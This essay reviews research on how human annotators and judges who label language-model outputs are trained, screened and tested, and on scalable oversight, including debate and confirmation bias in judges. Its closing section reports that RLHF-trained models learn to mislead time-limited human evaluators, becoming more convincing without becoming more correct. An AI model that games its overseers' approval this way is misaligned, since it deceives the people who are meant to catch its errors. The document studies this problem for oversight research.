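The system had no advantage on the leaves over random images. Each category of leaf included several species that looked different, and people often learned to recognise only one of them. In the courtyard, someone who had learned what dry paving looks like might still mistake wet or mossy slabs for something else. The algorithm needs information about such varieties to include them all.

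### From better labels to better learners

Most of the successful courses gave immediate feedback, but that wasn't enough on its own. People who practised on near-boundary lines were also told whether each answer was right, and they did badly afterwards. Results depended on what the feedback covered and which examples people practised on. Pulakos's trainees improved most when they discussed the managers' behaviour rather than the pattern of their own scores, and online workers learned to identify mushrooms and butterflies best from examples that started out easy or matched what they still needed to learn. Self-assessment may have worked without any right answers, but it did give people explicit criteria to apply to their own work.

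Neither the workplace studies nor the experiments with lines, mushrooms and butterflies trained a model on people's labels, so the benefit to a learner can only be calculated. The rise in accuracy from 61% to 73% on the mushrooms would make each label about 4.5 times as informative, according to the formula for the information in a two-way choice. This assumes that the remaining errors are random and don't come from a shared misconception, which a model would learn too.

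Training can spread such a misconception even while it makes each person more accurate. Suppose three annotators label every patch of the courtyard, and the company uses the majority vote. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right about 90% of the time. The company then gives them a course that raises their individual accuracy to 85% but teaches all three to count moss as grass. If all their remaining errors come from this misconception, they mislabel the same patches, and the vote is right only 85% of the time. Testing the annotators individually would show an improvement, but the robot would be learning from worse labels than before.

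## Evidence from people who judge language-model answers

Several language-model developers have published how they hire, instruct and check the annotators whose preferences they train on. They describe a lot of annotator training but rarely measure its effect, because their aim was a good model and they had little reason to pay for a comparison group.

### Early annotation projects at OpenAI

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators picked the best of four texts. For summaries of online posts, their choice matched the researchers' 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers left quality control mostly to a labelling company and checked agreement only afterwards. The finished model's summaries copied heavily from the original text. Annotators liked them, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

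In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), new annotators began with paid practice on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they found out immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why, much as in frame-of-reference training. The researchers kept the annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

Checks continued during the main work. Before reading a post, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. Each annotator got between 10% and 20% of their questions from a common pool, so that the researchers could compare annotators and show them where they disagreed. The researchers also answered annotators' questions in a chat room, held occasional video calls and fired the weakest performers.

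On one set of pairs, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the annotators were about as close to the researchers as the researchers were to one another. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with the researchers rose from 0.17 in the 2019 project to 0.54 in this one. The rise can't be attributed to the course alone, because the team also tested people, dismissed some, paid by the hour and gave up the very fast turnaround of the earlier project.

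Researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a pair, perhaps because they pointed out details to each other or because one of them gave in. Taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% without additional training. The team still usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers. This did not improve the *reward model*, the network that learns from comparisons to score answers. All the annotators had passed the initial test, and even the lowest agreement rates were around 65%, so the labels from these annotators still contained some information. Ordinary chatbot users haven't passed a test, which may be why Cai and Li got better results by keeping only the labels of users who seemed attentive.

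### Screening for sensitivity

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors judged answers to all kinds of customer requests, some of them offensive. OpenAI therefore tested applicants on flagging sensitive text, ranking answers and writing replies to delicate requests, and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. To pass, applicants needed roughly 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and about 6 out of 7 for their replies.

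Successful applicants then received introductory training and worked from detailed instructions, which changed during the project. They had to put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models, so even an annotator who had learned the first rule perfectly would have made mistakes by applying it during evaluation.

OpenAI also hired annotators from the same companies without testing them. These annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, so the test evidently didn't select a more uniform group. The screened annotators may have been more perceptive, since a person who notices an offensive implication will disagree with someone who misses it. The two groups may also have judged different answers.

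Who did the labelling seems to have made little difference to what the reward models learned. The researchers divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to all five groups, including any mistakes the annotators shared.

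Later projects varied the mix of teaching and testing. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second annotator often gave detailed comments to the first, who could reply. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, relied on selection. Its researchers tested 50 people with university degrees on ten easy pairs, required at least nine correct answers, and hired 16 of them. Someone who guessed would pass about 1% of the time, so the test excludes careless people. It can't show who is good at hard pairs, and the successful applicants agreed only about 67% of the time on the real task.

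### Guidelines and tools

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of instructions. They had the same annotators check three sets of comparisons with increasing amounts of help. They then trained a reward model on each resulting set and averaged each model's scores on several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
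| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the request and a guideline for judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

A language model had written the descriptions and guidelines separately for each pair. These covered the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, and what qualities the user probably wanted. Under the full protocol, annotators had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could ask models for help but had to make the final decision themselves.

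The three sets contained different pairs, and in a check beforehand, reward models trained on them differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotation could therefore be noise, and the extra 0.7 points from the guidelines are only slightly larger than that 0.6-point difference. The gain from the full protocol is much too large to be noise. Looking things up probably helped annotators more than being told what to look for.

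None of this work tested whether annotators gained a lasting skill, because nobody measured their performance after the help was removed. Annotators may also have remembered criteria from one condition and applied them in another, which would make the differences between the conditions look smaller.

The human labels also served as examples for language models that labelled many more pairs. Without such examples, labelling by language models improved the reward model by only 0.1 points. Training annotators could therefore be more worthwhile, since each careful judgement influences many machine labels, but a misconception from a bad course would also affect many labels.

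### Specialists

Someone who can't program may struggle to judge a program even with good guidelines. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore gave science questions to people with relevant degrees, programming questions to people with software engineering experience, and questions in languages other than English to fluent speakers. More than 6,400 people contributed to the resulting dataset of about 40,000 comparisons.

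Agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements as worse than small ones, of 0.89. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to how they cleaned the data. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most. They also dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so this filter would turn pure guessing into perfect agreement. The annotators used a six-point scale, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

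The specialists in science and programming had almost the same kappa as the generalists. Their questions may have been harder, so their expertise may still have helped.

Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on the programmers' comparisons was worse at identifying correct programs than one trained only on the science comparisons. On the 42 programming questions in JudgeBench, a test of telling right answers from wrong ones, the programmers' model scored 54.8% and the science model 66.7%. That is a difference of only five answers, but a second benchmark suggests a likely reason for it, which is that the programmers' model favored longer or better formatted answers. It scored 94.0% when the right answer was the longer or better formatted one, and 52.2% when the wrong answer was.

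The guidelines had told the programmers to consider whether code was well commented and followed an accepted style, as well as whether it worked. They apparently did so, and the reward model learned to value presentation too. Wang and colleagues point out that this is useful in real software projects, where other people read the code. A developer who wanted a model to check correctness would need different guidelines rather than better programmers.

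Labelling companies may also teach annotators habits that nobody requested. The annotators who compared English answers worked for one company and mostly called an answer "better" or "much better". Comparisons in other languages came from a second company, where annotators more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give strong verdicts. Easier questions in the other languages could also explain the difference.

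It is unclear which company's data was better for the learner. The reward model trained on the other languages preferred a short correct answer to a long incorrect one 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the English reward model. But when the researchers trained a chatbot with each reward model, the English one raised the chatbot's score on 500 difficult requests from 62.4 to 87.0, while the other raised it only to 69.8. Anyone who compares two groups of annotators through reward models should therefore also check how well the resulting chatbots perform.

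### Designers who sketch instead of choosing

Skilled people may also give poor feedback because the interface doesn't let them express what they know. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment in which 21 professional designers gave feedback on web pages designed by a language model. They used four methods: choosing the better of two pages, writing comments on a page, drawing on it and attaching notes, and editing it themselves. For each method, they watched a short tutorial and then used the method for ten and a half minutes.

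The researchers turned all the feedback into pairs of a better and a worse page. A language model made the changes requested in the comments and sketches, and the changed page counted as the better one. Six researchers then judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which page was supposed to be better.

| Feedback | Amount collected | Researchers agreed | Effect on the page-designing model |
|---|---|---|---|
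| Choosing between two pages | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worse than with any other feedback |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | No clear improvement |
| Sketches with notes | 181 | 63.6% | Largest improvement |
| Edits | 64 | 76.1% | Improvement |

Choosing was by far the fastest method, but the researchers agreed with the resulting labels no more often than chance. Edits produced the cleanest labels but took almost three and a half minutes each, so sketches were the best compromise between speed and label quality.

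The agreement figures exaggerate the difference between the methods because the edited pairs were easier to judge. Designers had to choose between two pages that had both passed an automatic quality filter, so the pages were close in quality. An edited pair set a flawed page beside the same page after a professional had worked on it. The same six researchers also judged the final models, with only about 27 comparisons for each pair of models.

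Even so, the designers had from two to more than 30 years of experience, so a course on comparing web pages would probably have taught them little. They were good at finding and fixing flaws, but they couldn't explain a flaw or show how to fix it by clicking on the better of two flawed pages.

### How a developer could measure its own course

These projects changed several things at once. According to Wang and colleagues, the original HelpSteer project in 2023 gave annotators a training course and trial assignments and admitted only those who passed, so any effects of training and selection are hard to separate. Pay complicates this further, because a higher rate can attract better applicants and also make existing annotators more careful.

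A developer could test the course by randomly choosing half of its new annotators to take it a month later than the rest, then comparing reward models trained on each group's labels from that month. Every annotator would still be trained, but those who waited might produce worse labels during that month.

### Judging what one doesn't know

An annotator with a search engine can check a date or a short program. A legal argument or a medical diagnosis in an unfamiliar field is much harder to check, and models increasingly answer questions that few people could answer themselves. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how people can supervise systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. One proposal is *debate*, in which two copies of a model generate arguments for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Debate works only if true arguments are easier to defend than false ones in front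 of a human judge.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that researchers could study human judges before models were good enough to debate, by having people play the debaters as well as the judge. They wanted to know how well people judge without preparation, whether some are reliably better than others, whether training improves them, and whether the skill carries over from one subject to another.

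In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested judges who knew the model's answer, or could ask the model for it, and knew that the model was usually right. This is a realistic handicap, because an annotator who checks a generally excellent model has much less reason to be suspicious than a judge in an experiment that assigns a model to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

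### Questioning a model that is usually right

For the first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked and then gave a final answer. When asked directly, the chatbot correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions.

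Everyone received advice on how to question the model. They could ask for specific facts before asking for the answer, clear the conversation and ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question, and ask for the model's detailed reasoning. Participants in an earlier experiment had used these strategies and done well.

People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have got 75% by always accepting the chatbot's answer (p = 0.007). Each person faced one question that the chatbot had got wrong, 192 in total, and people answered 72 of these correctly. But they also gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 questions that the chatbot had got right, so rejecting its answers lowered their accuracy overall.

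Not all 72 successes required skill either. In 20 of these conversations, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. The advice may have helped them, but everyone received it, so the experiment can't show whether it did.

Half of the participants also read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each option, before they questioned it. This made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but it did improve accuracy on the questions that the chatbot had got wrong (p < 0.001), a comparison the researchers hadn't planned. The arguments made people more cautious. On average, those who had read them raised their confidence in the chatbot's answer by an amount that would take someone from 50% to 74%, compared with 50% to 83% for the others.

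Selecting good judges in advance looked difficult. Judges' accuracy correlated only weakly with their scores on tests of numeracy (0.25) and logical reasoning (0.15), and neither score reliably predicted accuracy in further analyses. Telling half of the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning had no significant effect.

### Online research and rising confidence

The first experiment gave people about seven minutes per question and no way to check the chatbot's claims. In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 similar questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. They had passed a short version of the task, and most earned at least $840. Before researching each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. Half also received six questions from GPT-4 that they could investigate to check its answer.

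The suggested questions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, and neither group did better than the model. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong considered only about 40% of them likely to lead a beginner in a useful direction. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who could earn $15 for every correct answer. That group also had different instructions, so the money may not be the reason.

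People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people seem to have become surer of the conclusion each time they confirmed one. Someone who checks a mistaken legal argument may find that the statute exists, the quotation is accurate and the court did decide the case, but never ask whether the statute applies.

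Ten other people did the research without seeing any answer by GPT-4. They averaged 73%, the same as those who had its help, but their scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and two got 50% and 58%. The group was very small and not randomly assigned, but the result suggests that seeing the model's answer first makes strong and weak participants score more alike. A course for judges might achieve more if they investigated each question before seeing the answer, rather than making only a quick first guess as participants did in the main experiment.

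Recchia and colleagues also tried to pass the best judges' skill on to a model. They showed a chatbot each participant's conversations from the first experiment and told it to imitate that person's questioning on 72 new questions. No one's approach raised its accuracy from 75% to the 85% needed for the bonus. The best result, 84.9%, came from imitating someone who had held very long conversations. These may have helped mainly by giving the chatbot more chances to reconsider. The team then trained GPT-4o on 72 examples of online research by the two people who had scored about 90%. This did not make its answers more accurate than asking it directly, though more examples might have helped.

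### Why an earlier result looked better

The advice in the first experiment came from work by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, in which people who could talk to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues found in that data that, on factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached the wrong one. A second set of data showed a larger gap, 3.6 compared with 5.8. Questions about a long text showed no such pattern.

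They suggest that on the factual questions, people may have answered when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. This can beat the model without any skill at evaluating it. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, knows which ones these are, and accepts the model's answer to the rest. If the model is right 75% of the time on both kinds, the person scores

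0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.825

The advantage disappears once the person has no knowledge that the model lacks. Models have become much better since 2022, so an overseer with ordinary general knowledge can no longer count on having this advantage.

But the message counts are weak evidence for this explanation. People probably ask more about questions they find difficult, and they would get more of those wrong no matter how good their questioning was. An experiment that randomly assigned people to short or long conversations could distinguish the two explanations.

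### Practice at judging debates

Debate gives a judge a second expert to point out the first one's mistakes. As Recchia and colleagues recount, experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024 found that people judge more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. That adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so it was a weak baseline. A model that argues for its own answer is much harder to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with a frontier model arguing for its own answer.

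These experiments compare formats, so a higher score for debate can't show whether judges get better with practice. A study by Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters, not the judges. The debaters practised against copies of themselves, which improved the judges' accuracy. To test whether practice helps judges, researchers could tell a random half of them the right answer after each debate and then have everyone judge debates on a new subject. That final test should include many debates where the stronger debater is wrong, because a judge who had only learned to trust the better speaker would misjudge those.

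### When the learner adapts to the judge

A judge's accuracy can fall after the model is trained, even if the judge hasn't changed. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. The judge approves 60% of its answers. If the model learns a style that gets 60% of its wrong answers approved, its approval rate rises to 75%, although it is right no more often. An algorithm that maximises approval rewards this increase as much as an equal increase from better answers.

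In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training models on human approval made them more convincing but no better at their tasks. People with limited time evaluated the models' answers before and after the training. Afterward, they accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on questions about a long text and about 18 points more often on programming problems.

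A judge's consistent errors don't average out over many labels as random slips do, because the model tries a huge number of answers and keeps whatever earns approval. A weakness that rarely shows up in an ordinary test can therefore end up determining the model's behaviour. A company that trains its judges should test them again on answers from the model trained on their approval, with right and wrong answers mixed in known proportions. If the judges accept more wrong answers than before, their training needs updating.
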